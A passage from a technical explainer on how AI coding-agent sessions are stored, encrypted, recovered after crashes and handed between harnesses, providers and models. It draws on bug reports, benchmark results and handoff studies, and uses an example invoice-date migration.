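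Vaughan reports that a contributor from OpenAI declined the requested change in July, saying that "the protocol remains under development". Codex was still changing quickly, and a release on 21 July included work to stabilise MultiAgentV2. The issue was still open on 27 July, and Vaughan wrote that it had received no official response, apparently not counting the contributor's remark as one. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly since. It also hasn't disclosed whether the compliance service it offers to large customers retains readable copies.

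In the meantime, Vaughan suggests three workarounds. A developer can choose Luna, which is a weaker model, or run two separate Codex sessions and pass the task between them in a file. An organisation can also block the affected models for all its staff. These methods keep the instruction readable because Codex never creates an encrypted one.

Two of Vaughan's other suggestions look doubtful because they require the task's plain text to be on the developer's machine at some point. One is to read the task in the prompt where Codex asks permission to start a subagent, and the other is to log it with a hook. If OpenAI's server encrypts the task before sending it, the prompt and the hook will receive only ciphertext. Vaughan acknowledges this possibility for the hook but not for the prompt.

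### What retained state is worth

Zechner treats everything on the provider's side of a session as scratch data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports a test suggesting that losing this data can do considerable harm. The benchmark is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

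In the benchmark's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI then ran the same model in its own harness, with settings that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacted the history when it grew too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

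The official harness had deleted the reasoning after every action. The model's context still held its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it spent many tokens working out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began discarding the oldest messages, including the model's early observations.

OpenAI says it first retained the reasoning and then used compaction instead of discarding old messages. It reports an improvement at each step but gives a score only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell from the published result how much each contributed. The length limits also differed, because OpenAI measured its limit of 175,000 in tokens. It considers this difference small because most of the text was game grids, in which each character is about one token.

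Two further limits affect how the result applies to stored sessions. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness ran GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions unlike those it was trained in. A model trained without retained reasoning might lose less. The test also compared keeping state with losing it, and did not test whether the state has to be secret. A harness that kept the same reasoning in readable form might have scored just as well.

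The higher score made it harder to compare companies' models. According to The Decoder, it put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, but only with settings the official test didn't use. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each provider choose its own settings, but considered it acceptable as long as readers are clearly told the settings and the cost.

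ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since tested a newer OpenAI model both ways in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward visible notes it chooses, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the opaque reasoning and uses compaction. The tests used a set of games that isn't fully public. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model should reason before it acts.

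| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Gain in percentage points | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 34% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 51% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 54% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 60% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 44% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 53% |

In its summary, ARC Prize compares each harness's best score, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gain ranges from about 36 percentage points at "max" to about 80 at "low". The runs that kept their state also cost less at every level. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens in total.

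The bottom row is the most direct evidence on the value of hidden reasoning. If "none" means that the model produced no hidden reasoning, the harness had none to keep, and most of the score's rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would have come from keeping and compacting the ordinary history. A harness can keep that history in readable form, so the row gives some support to Zechner's view that the visible messages matter most.

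Readable state can still be hard to understand. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone who knows the game can work out that this is a sequence of moves, but would struggle with pages of such notes from an unfamiliar project.

These gains may not be as large in coding. An agent that forgets the rules of a puzzle must rediscover them by experiment. In a software project, much of what an agent has learned survives in the files. A new agent that opens `dates.py` and runs the tests can recover most of what the first agent knew about the date problem, but not which other fixes the first agent considered and rejected. The loss from moving a session to another provider should therefore be greatest in long investigations that have not yet produced any code.

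### Why providers encrypt

OpenAI has confirmed only some of its reasons for encrypting these items. Bolin and the company's documentation both connect encrypted reasoning and encrypted compaction with stateless requests and Zero Data Retention. This explains why the items are on the customer's machine but not why the customer can't read them, since plain text could be sent to the server and back just as well. Bolin also describes the reasoning as "proprietary", which suggests a commercial reason too.

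OpenAI has confirmed the change to subagent instructions but given no reason, according to The Decoder. Many developers suspect that the company wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a stronger one. These instructions would be useful training material because they show how a strong model divides up a problem. Observers had recently suspected that the Chinese company Zhipu AI distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Encrypting the instructions would withhold only part of what a competitor could use, because the agent's commands, code and final answers remain readable.

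The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason for the June change. OpenAI's interface already encrypts intermediate data so that it can continue a session without storing plain text on its own servers, and the change may extend that practice. But until June, Codex kept the instructions in plain text on the user's machine and sent them from there to the subagent, so OpenAI didn't need encryption to avoid storing them. Encrypting them also adds little privacy on the user's own disk, where the rest of the transcript is in plain text.

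*Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions another theory, that encryption protects the messages from alteration on their way to the subagent. A digital signature would also do that, by letting the server detect any change, and would leave the text readable.

OpenAI encrypts instructions from its larger GPT-5.6 models but leaves those from the smallest, Luna, readable. It may be protecting the output most worth copying, or it may be introducing a new protocol gradually and may not have moved Luna to it yet.

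Remizov's proposal is more useful for telling the explanations apart. Vaughan believes that an audit copy would preserve whatever protection OpenAI is seeking. That is true if the purpose is stateless delivery or protection from alteration, because the encrypted message would still travel as it does now. But if the purpose is to prevent distillation, a readable copy would give competitors the text that OpenAI encrypts. OpenAI's refusal therefore fits the distillation theory somewhat better than the others, although the reason its contributor gave, that the protocol is unfinished, would also be enough to explain it.

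## Can a session be recovered after a failure?

A developer can usually recover most of a session, because the developer's disk, the provider's servers and the running harness each hold part of it, and most failures destroy only one of those parts.

| Failure | What survives | What must be redone | What is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness crashes | Records already in the session file, and the project's files | The model call in progress, and perhaps a tool call | Unsaved text, and processes that ended with the harness |
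| The local session file suffers damage or deletion | The project's files, undamaged records and any backup | Explaining the task to a new session | Records without a backup |
| The connection drops during a reply | The history up to the last request | The reply, unless the provider finished and stored it | Usually the partial reply |
| The provider loses its copy | The local session file, if the harness kept one | Sending the full history again | Anything that existed only on the provider's servers |
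| The user loses the account | Local files, including the readable transcript | Arranging access through another account or provider | Sessions on the provider's machines, and probably the use of opaque items |

### Crashes and the append-only log

Claude Code, Codex and Pi save each session as an append-only log, adding new records to the end of the file and leaving the earlier lines alone. If Ana's harness crashes after saving record 5, the restarted harness reads records 1 to 5, rebuilds the prompt and repeats the model call that would have produced record 6. The new reply may differ from the lost one, but the work before it is intact.

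A crash can also interrupt a write and leave a partial line at the end of the file. Each JSONL record has its own line, so the harness can discard the fragment and use the rest. Release notes from April 2026, in Anthropic's *claude code*, list a fix for large sessions that failed to resume because an unclean shutdown had corrupted one line. Claude Code now skips corrupted lines.

A record missing from the middle does more harm, because each record links to its parent. If record 5 never reaches the disk, a harness that follows the links back from record 8 gets no further than record 6. Records 1 to 4 are still in the file, but the model won't receive them. Anthropic fixed breaks of this kind in version 2.1.91, in April 2026. They could occur when Claude Code failed to write to the transcript without showing an error. Anthropic says that since 21 July, Claude Code has warned users when writes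 are failing, for example because the disk is full.

Power cuts are harder to guard against than program crashes. An operating system often holds new data in memory before copying it to disk, so a power cut can erase records the harness had already written.

### What resuming leaves out

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, resuming a Claude Code session restores its messages, tool calls and results, and usually its model. If Claude Code had compacted the session, it loads the latest summary and anything that summary didn't cover, but not the messages the summary replaced. Some hidden reasoning can also be lost. On 4 November, Anthropic removed a fix that preserved the model's earlier thinking in conversations begun on version 2.1.286 or older.

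Processes that were running when the crash happened don't restart. If a background command or subagent ended with the harness, a note in the transcript says it didn't finish, and the model receives that note only when the user sends another prompt. But since 29 June 2026, long-running commands in background sessions can survive a restart of the session's own process.

Permissions depend on how the user reopens the session. With `claude --resume <session-id>`, Claude Code normally restores the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. If the user picks the session from the list at launch, it generally starts in the same mode as a new session. With either method, Claude Code usually restores plan mode, in which the agent must present a plan for approval. The user also has to repeat some launch options, including any that gave the agent access to extra folders.

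Codex restores the working directory, model provider, reasoning effort and sandbox mode (the limits on what commands may touch), as Vaughan described in April 2026. But it used to infer the state of the environment from scattered items in the transcript, sometimes incorrectly. According to *World State Persistence* (2026), the model could repeat file changes it had already made, or miss changes someone else had made while the session was closed.

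On 25 June 2026 OpenAI merged a fix that adds `world_state` records to the session file. Codex writes a full description of the environment at the start and after each compaction, and records only changed values in between. It always writes the conversation before the matching `world_state` record, so a crash between the two can cause Codex to send the model the same change twice, but not to omit it. *World State Persistence* puts the extra storage at 5 to 15 KB for a session of 50 turns.

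These records describe the environment but don't recreate it. *Ghost Outside the Shell* (2026), a blog post by Think Notes, a company that sells session storage, plays down this limit. It argues that a capable model can read in the log that it cloned a repository and installed certain packages, then do so again on a new machine. The post concedes that heavy environments and weaker models may still need a preserved disk. Repeating the logged steps can restore anything the agent can download or regenerate, but not data that changed outside its machine. Neither resuming a session nor replacing its container can reverse a payment or show the agent whether a database has already been altered.

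### An interrupted database migration

Suppose Ana's invoice database stores due dates as text with the month first, and she asks the agent to put the day first. The agent runs a migration, a command that changes the data already in a database:

```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET due = substr(due,4,2) || '/' || substr(due,1,2) || substr(due,6);
```

Suppose an agent runs a command that swaps the day and month in a database's dates, turning 03/25/2026 into 25/03/2026. The database completes the change, but the harness crashes before saving the result, so the session file contains a tool call with no result. The file would look the same if the harness had crashed before the command reached the database.

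Either guess can do damage. If the migration succeeded and the resumed agent runs it again, the second run swaps every date back, and the database reports success both times. If the migration never ran and the agent assumes it did, the dates stay month-first while the repaired `parse_date` reads them day-first.

The difficulty would disappear if the command were idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. For an idempotent operation f, f(f(x)) = f(x), but for the swap above, f(f(x)) = x. The agent could have written the new dates to a separate column instead:

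```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET due_iso = substr(due,7,4) || '-' || substr(due,1,2) || '-' || substr(due,4,2);
```

Running this twice gives the same dates as running it once, as long as nobody changes `due` between runs. Another common method is to keep a table of completed migrations in the same database. If the database commits the change and its table entry together, a second run finds the entry and does nothing. Codex's environment records are also idempotent, since setting the working directory to the same folder twice is harmless.

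If the agent has already run the unsafe version, it should check the due dates before changing anything else. The swap happened if a date begins with 25, and didn't if the 25 is in the middle. If every date in the table falls in the first twelve days of a month, the dates can't show whether the swap happened, and Ana needs a backup or the database's log.

Some sessions have repeated work after a failure. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) fixed a fault in Claude Desktop that could make a session on a remote machine run a tool twice. This could happen if the application quit, updated or lost its connection during a call to a connector (a link to an outside service). In July, with version 2.1.200, Anthropic had fixed background sessions that stalled, restarted and then repeated a turn the user had cancelled.

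#### Recording the intent first

The tool call in the transcript shows that the model generated a request for the migration, but not whether the harness began to run it. The harness might still have been waiting for Ana's permission. A harness can reduce this uncertainty by saving a second record just before it runs a command. If that record is missing after a crash, the command never started and the agent can safely run it. If the record is there, the outcome is uncertain, but the record identifies which action to check.

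Charlie Labs, a company that builds coding agents, uses this method so that a call interrupted by a crash doesn't look as if it never began. Earendil plans to build Pi's whole new runtime around it, and *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* describes the 3,446-line specification. Before any action with outside effects, Pi would record what it is about to do and the identifier it will save the result under. After a crash, the new process would look for a result with that identifier.

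For a tool call, the specification works through five points at which a crash could come. They lead to three different recoveries:

| When the crash comes | What the log holds | What Pi would do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start record | The model's request | Go through the whole call again, including the permission check |
| After the start record, before the saved result | The request and the start record | Run the tool again only if it counts as safe to repeat; otherwise save an "interrupted" result |
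| After the saved result | All three | Continue with the next step |

Each tool declares itself `safe` or `never` to indicate whether Pi may repeat it. Pi saves this value in the start record. After a crash, Pi repeats the call only if both the saved value and the tool's current value are `safe`, because a programmer may have changed the tool since. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands would have to be `never`, since some commands, like the date swap, are unsafe to repeat. Ana's agent would then receive the "interrupted" result and have to inspect the database.

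The "interrupted" result also helps keep the session usable. Anthropic's API rejects a history in which a tool call has no result, as alco (2026) found with another agent runtime in *Fix pending tool result causing Anthropic API contract violation on runtime restart*. A crash during a tool call could therefore leave a session that the provider would not continue. An invented successful result would satisfy the API but mislead the model, so the harness should supply a result that marks the outcome as unknown.

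Pydantic's *step persistence* documentation, written for a toolkit used to build agents, describes two policies developers can choose for handling interrupted tool calls. Under the simpler one, the toolkit lists the calls that had started, and the developer decides whether repeating them is safe. Under the other, a separate engine automatically retries the interrupted call, which suits idempotent tools but would be dangerous for Ana's migration. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not rerun a tool that was still running when the harness stopped.

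Pi's design also covers repeated failures. It saves the retry count to disk, so a request that crashes the harness every time can't reset the count and spend money forever. Earendil plans to test the design by stopping the program before every action, reopening the saved state and running the recovery twice, to check that a crash during recovery is also harmless.

This protection requires six separate writes for an ordinary turn with a single tool call, allows only one process to write to a session at a time, and by default still doesn't guarantee that data survives a power cut. *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* considers it worthwhile for a job that runs for hours, but not for a short back-and-forth. However, what a job changes may matter more than how long it runs. A two-minute session that migrates a database needs an intent record more than one that spends all night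 reading code.

### File checkpoints and rewinding

Resuming a session continues the conversation from its end. Claude Code can also return to an earlier point, called a checkpoint, with the `/rewind` command, which restores the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100.

In the date-parsing session, Ana could undo the edit to `dates.py` but keep the conversation about it, so that the agent still has a record of what it tried. She couldn't return to a point between two edits that the agent made in response to one prompt. If an agent works unattended for an hour, the nearest checkpoint may be an hour old.

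Rewinding covers only some changes to files. Claude Code takes snapshots when the agent uses its file-editing tools, but not when a shell command deletes or rewrites a file. Since 22 October 2026, the excluded commands have included `sed -i`, a common command for editing text in place, which Anthropic previously treated as an ordinary edit. Rewinding also leaves most subagents' edits in place and skips files that are symbolic or hard links to other locations. Changes that Ana makes in her own editor usually aren't tracked, and rewinding cannot undo the migration.

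Archiving the session file may not preserve the ability to rewind. Pearce inferred from `file-history-snapshot` lines that the transcript includes the file history, but Anthropic refers to snapshot files that Claude Code deletes on their own schedule. By default, this happens about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot. If a checkpoint's snapshots have been deleted, rewinding to it can end with the message "No files were restored". Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. If Ana commits before each risky task, she can return to a version that includes shell edits and subagents' work, as long as Git tracks the files.

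### Damaged, deleted and hidden session files

Users often report that their history has been destroyed when it is only missing from the session menu. Many harnesses build this menu from an index, a separate list of sessions. If the index fails, the menu is empty, but the transcripts are still on the disk.

This happened to a user of Google's Antigravity after an abrupt restart. *[DATA LOSS] Session history permanently destroyed after unclean shutdown* describes an index reduced to 26 bytes with no entries, beside 100 intact conversation files totaling about 400 MB. The application had backed up the index after the crash, so the backup was empty too. *In case of an unplanned shutdown, all conversation gets lost* describes the same problem in Antigravity 2.1.1 after the user's computer restarted overnight, probably for a Windows update. Cursor, another coding tool, has had this problem too.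 In *LOST All my chat history*, a reply to sl11 called it a known issue and pointed to a folder that probably still contained the transcripts.

An index is derived from the session files, so a harness should be able to rebuild it, but that doesn't always help the user. In *Codex desktop stopped showing local threads after update*, a user rebuilt part of the index, cleared the cache and restarted the application, but the sessions still didn't appear.

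Claude Code had a milder form of the fault in February 2026, when users with hundreds of sessions on disk could see only a few of them. In version 2.1.47, Anthropic raised the number of sessions initially shown from 10 to 50 and fixed a bug that kept `/resume` from finding sessions whose first message was longer than 16 KB. Anyone who started sessions by pasting in a long plan would have hit this bug regularly.

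The damage to a session file can be very small. Daniel (2026) restarted the Codex app on 4 February and found that all his sessions had vanished. The cause was U+2028, a rare line-break character. JSON allows it inside a record, but a program that treats it as the end of a line will cut the record in two. The sessions came back after Daniel removed the characters. An OpenAI employee told him that the next release would fix the problem.

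Users can also cause problems by accident. If a user resumes one Claude Code session in two terminals, messages from both mix in a single transcript. If a user restores a backup by hand and leaves copies in two other projects' folders, Claude Code doesn't choose between the copies and reports that it can't find the session.

If the session file is gone, only a backup can restore it. In some cases, the file never existed. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.170, Claude Code could fail to save any transcript when a developer launched it from the terminal inside VS Code. Ana would then have to start a new session from the project's files alone.

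### Dropped connections

If the connection breaks while the model is replying, the harness has the whole history and part of the new reply. It usually sends the request again. Since 29 June 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has by default abandoned and retried any reply when no data arrives for five minutes. The second reply may take a different approach, and the developer may pay for both. Pi's planned runtime is therefore designed to record the cost of every attempt, including those it discards.

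People who build harnesses can instead use OpenAI's background mode, in which the server keeps generating the reply after the connection drops. OpenAI's *Background mode* shows how the client records the number of the last event it received and, on reconnecting, asks for the events after it.

A client has only a short time to resume streaming a reply. In *[stream, background] This response can no longer be streamed*, one developer received an error because the reply was more than five minutes old. After that, the client can still fetch the finished reply by its identifier if OpenAI has stored it. In *Responses API*, another developer who had asked for storage closed the connection and saw the complete reply appear ten minutes later.

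A dropped connection can also damage the session file. In a Codex bug dating back to at least October 2025, the connection failed after the model had called a tool and the tool had finished changing the project. Codex saved the call without its result, and then would not reopen the session because the result was missing.

### Expired server-side state

Ronacher wrote in November 2025 that if a provider deletes its copy of a conversation, the developer should be able to replay everything from scratch, and complained that OpenAI's Responses API did not allow this.

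Ronacher's complaint no longer applies to a harness that keeps complete records. According to its October 2026 documentation, OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default and tells developers to save every item in each response. Resending the full history after an identifier expires can therefore restore the reasoning as well as the messages. Even in 2025, developers could come close to this by turning storage off and requesting the encrypted reasoning, as the sample code in OpenAI's *Conversation state* does for GPT-5.5. Ronacher was describing the other way of using the interface, in which OpenAI holds the history.

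OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, while items in a "conversation", a separate kind of stored object, have no such limit. A program that saved only the response identifiers loses the history when the responses expire. One that also saved the visible messages can restore those messages but not the model's reasoning. Identifiers may stop working much sooner. In *Stateful Responses API chain IDs not persisting for follow-up requests*, a developer who had turned storage on found that follow-up requests consistently failed after 30 to 60 seconds without activity.

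A full replay also requires OpenAI to decrypt the items it encrypted, which it has sometimes failed to do with messages to subagents. The replay restores only the conversation, not files in a container on the provider's servers.

### Lost accounts

A user who loses an account keeps any sessions saved on the local disk. Claude Code's terminal version stores sessions by project folder, so the user can sign in with a different account and still find them. In Claude Desktop, users can copy some sessions from an earlier organisation or another profile, although until 12 November 2026 the copies could lack attached files, according to Anthropic.

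Opaque items are less likely to remain usable after the change. OpenAI holds a decryption key for each customer, so a new account may be unable to use reasoning or compacted history from the old one. If OpenAI had compacted Ana's session, she would do better to start from the readable messages from before the compaction, provided her harness had kept them.

Sessions on the provider's machines are the most at risk, because the user can't download them without the account. Without it, Ana would lose access to everything in them except code already pushed to Git, even if the provider had not deleted it.

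## Can a session move to another agent or provider?

A developer may want to continue the same work with another agent or provider after losing an account, reaching a usage limit or seeing an agent repeat itself without making progress. How much of the session can be transferred depends on whether the developer changes the agent, the provider or both.

| Change | What carries over | What the developer loses or must set up again |
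|---|---|---|
| Another machine, same harness | The session file, including opaque items if the account is the same | Untracked project files, installed programs |
| Another model, same harness | Messages, tool calls and results, and the tools themselves | The KV cache, and sometimes the hidden reasoning |
| Another harness | Messages and past tool calls, after conversion | Tools, system prompt, permissions, checkpoints |
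| Another provider | Readable messages, tool calls and results | Opaque items, and anything stored only on the old provider's servers |

A switch from Codex to Claude Code changes the harness and the provider together, while a Pi user can change the provider alone.

Moving a session to another machine mostly means copying files. Git brings the tracked project files, and Ana copies the session file herself. Claude Code names a session's folder after the project's path, so if `/home/ana/invoices` on her desktop becomes `/Users/ana/invoices` on a laptop, the transcript belongs in a folder with a different name. The recorded tool calls still contain the old path, so the model may at first look for files in the wrong place.

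Many harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, have a `/model` command that changes the model mid-session. The new model receives the history the old one produced. It can't use the old model's KV cache, so it has to process the whole history again on its first call.

Pi can also change provider mid-session, but only on a "best-effort" basis, Zechner writes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025). If the user switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, Pi turns the readable part of Claude's thinking into ordinary message text between tags. Zechner isn't sure this makes sense, because the thinking that providers return doesn't show what the model did. Pi must also keep the signed data that providers attach to messages and send it back later, even when the user only switches between two models from one provider. In his reply to Ronacher about a week earlier, Zechner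 accepted some data loss as unavoidable and predicted that providers would probably never make these items interchangeable.

### Exports for people and exports for programs

Claude Code can export a conversation as plain text, and Pi can export one as a web page. In Markdown, records 4 and 5 of the date-parsing session might look like this:

```markdown
**Assistant:** edited `dates.py`, then ran `pytest test_dates.py`.
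**Result:** 6 passed.
```

A colleague or another model can follow this export, but it omits the exact text of the edit, the links between records and the labels that match each call to its result. A harness can't rebuild the session from it, so Ana can only paste it into a new session as one long message.

A copy of the JSONL file keeps those details, but each harness uses its own fields, so a shared JSONL format isn't enough for Codex to resume a Claude Code transcript. Pi's model library can save a conversation as JSON and later continue it with any model the library supports, because the library both writes and reads the fields.

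### Converting a session

Several free tools try to bridge the formats. The maker of *continues* wrote it for developers who reach a daily limit in the middle of debugging. Vaughan's *Cross-Agent Session Portability*, from June 2026, compares it with a second tool, casr. A converter typically works in five steps:

1. It reads the session in the original harness's own format, which is usually undocumented and may change with a new release.
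2. It maps each record to a common form. *baton*, another converter, uses four kinds of content: text, reasoning, tool calls and tool results.
3. It leaves out whatever the new agent can't use, such as encrypted reasoning.
4. Ideally, it notes what it left out.
5. It writes the result as a file the new harness can open, or as a document for the new agent to read.

The common form saves a lot of programming. Converting directly between n formats would require n(n−1) programs, or 72 for the nine formats that baton reads. With a common form, each format needs only a reader and a writer, or 18 programs in all.

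If Ana moves her session out of Codex, the test run might look like this after step 4:

```json
{"role":"assistant","origin":"codex","call":"c","tool":"shell","arguments":"pytest test_dates.py"}
{"role":"tool","origin":"codex","call":"c","output":"6 passed"}
{"type":"loss","origin":"codex","reason":"encrypted reasoning not imported"}
```

A converter can't read encrypted instructions to subagents either, so the new agent would receive a subagent's findings without its task.

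The tools differ most in the last step. One tool, continues, writes a prose document with the ten most recent messages by default, a list of changed files and a tally of commands, such as 47 shell calls with an example. Users can include between 3 and 50 messages, and a detailed document uses 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of the new agent's context window. The default would fit all eight of Ana's records but less than 1% of a 1,388-message session, the size of one of baton's examples.

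casr instead writes a session in the target harness's own format, with tool calls and results as separate records. *Continuo*, a menu-bar application for the Mac, does the same between Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode and opens the converted session ready to continue. This preserves more, but a change to either harness's format can break it.

baton describes its conversion as lossless, although its own figures show otherwise. Its maker converted a Claude Code session of 896 messages into other formats and back again. Of the 896, 736 survived the trip through Codex's format, 723 through Gemini CLI's and only 111 through that of Aider, which stores nothing but chat text.

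*What's New in My AI-MEMORY* (2026) describes ai-memory, a tool that leaves each session in its own harness and connects them through a shared log. It doesn't convert files because its developer considers that too fragile. When Ana leaves Codex, ai-memory copies the visible messages, the completed tool calls with their results, any readable compaction summaries and a record of the Git state into the log. It leaves out passwords, system prompts, encrypted records and hidden reasoning. If it can't read a private format, it adds a note about the loss.

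Claude Code then starts its own session, receives a limited amount of recent material from the log, and can search the rest. If Ana later returns to Codex, ai-memory resumes her original Codex session and supplies only what happened in the meantime. Codex should therefore still have the opaque items from her earlier work, which a converted copy would lack.

### Tools that don't match

A session from one program may not fit the tools available in another. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects editors to coding agents, has a command for loading old sessions. In *Resuming of existing sessions*, josevalim warns against using it for sessions from other programs. An editor adds its own tools when it starts a session, and these wouldn't be available in a session started by another program. The loaded history might also leave out what the editor can do, which would mislead the agent.

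A model can also misuse a tool that is present and correctly described. On 4 July 2026 Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reported that two new Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's edit tool. Applied to Ana's fix, a faulty call would look like this:

```json
{"path":"dates.py","edits":[{"oldText":"%m/%d/%Y","newText":"%d/%m/%Y","requireUnique":true}]}
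```

Pi's tool has no `requireUnique` field, so Pi rejects the call and asks the model to try again. The old and new text were correct in every faulty call that Ronacher inspected. The extra field had many different names, including `matchCase`, `notes` and `oldText2`.

The fault appeared only with some histories, after a model had read files and worked through a problem. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a short, fresh request. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier thinking from the history halved the failure rate. Anthropic's strict mode, which prevents the model from generating any field the tool doesn't define, eliminated the failures in his runs.

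Older Anthropic models didn't have the problem, and Ronacher suspects that training in Claude Code, or something like it, caused it. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old text, one new text and an optional third setting. Claude Code also ignores unknown fields and accepts several alternative names. A model trained there could add a stray field and still complete its task, so training would do little to discourage the habit. When using Pi's edit tool, which is structured differently, the model may still try to include an optional field and invent a name for it.

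Only Anthropic knows how it trained these models, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the details well. The OpenAI models that Ronacher tested didn't show the fault, although he had no access to GPT-5.6. For users, the fault caused an occasional failed call and a retry. Strict mode doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic limits how complex the tool definitions can be when it is on.

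### Handoff notes

Instead of converting the transcript, Ana can ask the first agent to write a note for the next one:

```text
Goal: parse_date must read 03/04/2026 as 3 April.
Changed: dates.py now expects the day first.
Evidence: pytest test_dates.py, 6 passed.
Uncertain: a subagent found two callers. Nobody has checked its search.
Next: search for other callers before merging.
```

The note works with any agent and uses few tokens, and Ana can correct it before passing it on. But it omits whatever its writer thought unimportant, and an agent that has just hit its usage limit can't write one. A converter can still read the file on disk in that case.

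baton's maker compared the two methods by asking a model for facts from slices of one long session. With the transcript, the model recalled 14 of 17 details, and with a handoff summary only 3. The missing details included version numbers and line counts, which an agent can often look up again in the project. The test therefore says little about whether the next agent would finish the job.

KC and Budathoki (2026) measured that directly in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a Qwen model during 75 software tasks, at moments such as its first edit or first test result, giving 181 starting points for a second agent. The second agent then continued from the same files with one of four levels of information. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, which are the second agent's actions and the tool results it received.

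| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full transcript | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and free-form notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

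Transcripts and notes both saved a lot of work, because an agent with only the files had to rediscover what its predecessor had changed, tested and ruled out. The effect on success was smaller. The transcript improved the solve rate for all three successors, but the notes produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral.

These rates make takeovers look easier than they are, because in 61 of the 181 cases the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. In the 110 cases that were simply unfinished, successors given only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6%. Giving each successor the form of extra information that helped it most raised that to 23.6% to 28.2%.

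The typical opening prompt with a transcript was 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. The transcript often made up for its length because the successor needed fewer steps later, but these were short benchmark tasks. A transcript from several days of work might not fit in the context window.

### Task success after a change of model

A full transcript can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through each of 500 software tasks, pairing Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The project files always carried over. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

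| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Cheaper model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

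Withholding the previous model's transcript gave the best results when the stronger model took over and the worst when the weaker model did. The models' solo scores differ between columns because each column covers only the tasks that were still running at the switch in that direction.

Continuing from Haiku's transcript was also expensive, at $1.61 per task compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. The long history made each call to Opus 2.2 times as expensive as a call with Haiku's summary. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku. With the OpenAI pair, continuing from the transcript was cheaper than using Sol throughout but solved far fewer tasks.

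*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, models tended to copy the working habits in an inherited history. A small model that usually typed short product searches wrote more detailed ones after reading a stronger model's history, and a strong model checked its work less often after reading a weaker one's. Performance also improved with a stronger model's history and worsened with a weaker one's, even when both models had got exactly the same earlier tasks right and wrong, so inherited mistakes can't be the whole cause. Summarizing the history reduced the copying, which helped strong models that took over from weak ones and hurt weak models that took over from strong ones.

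This also helps reconcile the two coding studies. Devstral had the lowest solve rate of KC and Budathoki's successor models when given only the files, and it gained the most from the transcript. If Ana is switching to a stronger model because the first one is stuck, she should probably give it just the files and perhaps a short note. She should bring the transcript if she is moving to a cheaper model to finish a job that is going well.

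#### Changing the maker as well

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested moving sessions between models from different makers. Work was handed in both directions between Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation, and each of three other models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The model taking over received the history either as part of its own conversation or as a log file it could search. When the history went into the conversation, a converter translated the visible text and tool calls and left out any reasoning hidden by the first model's maker.

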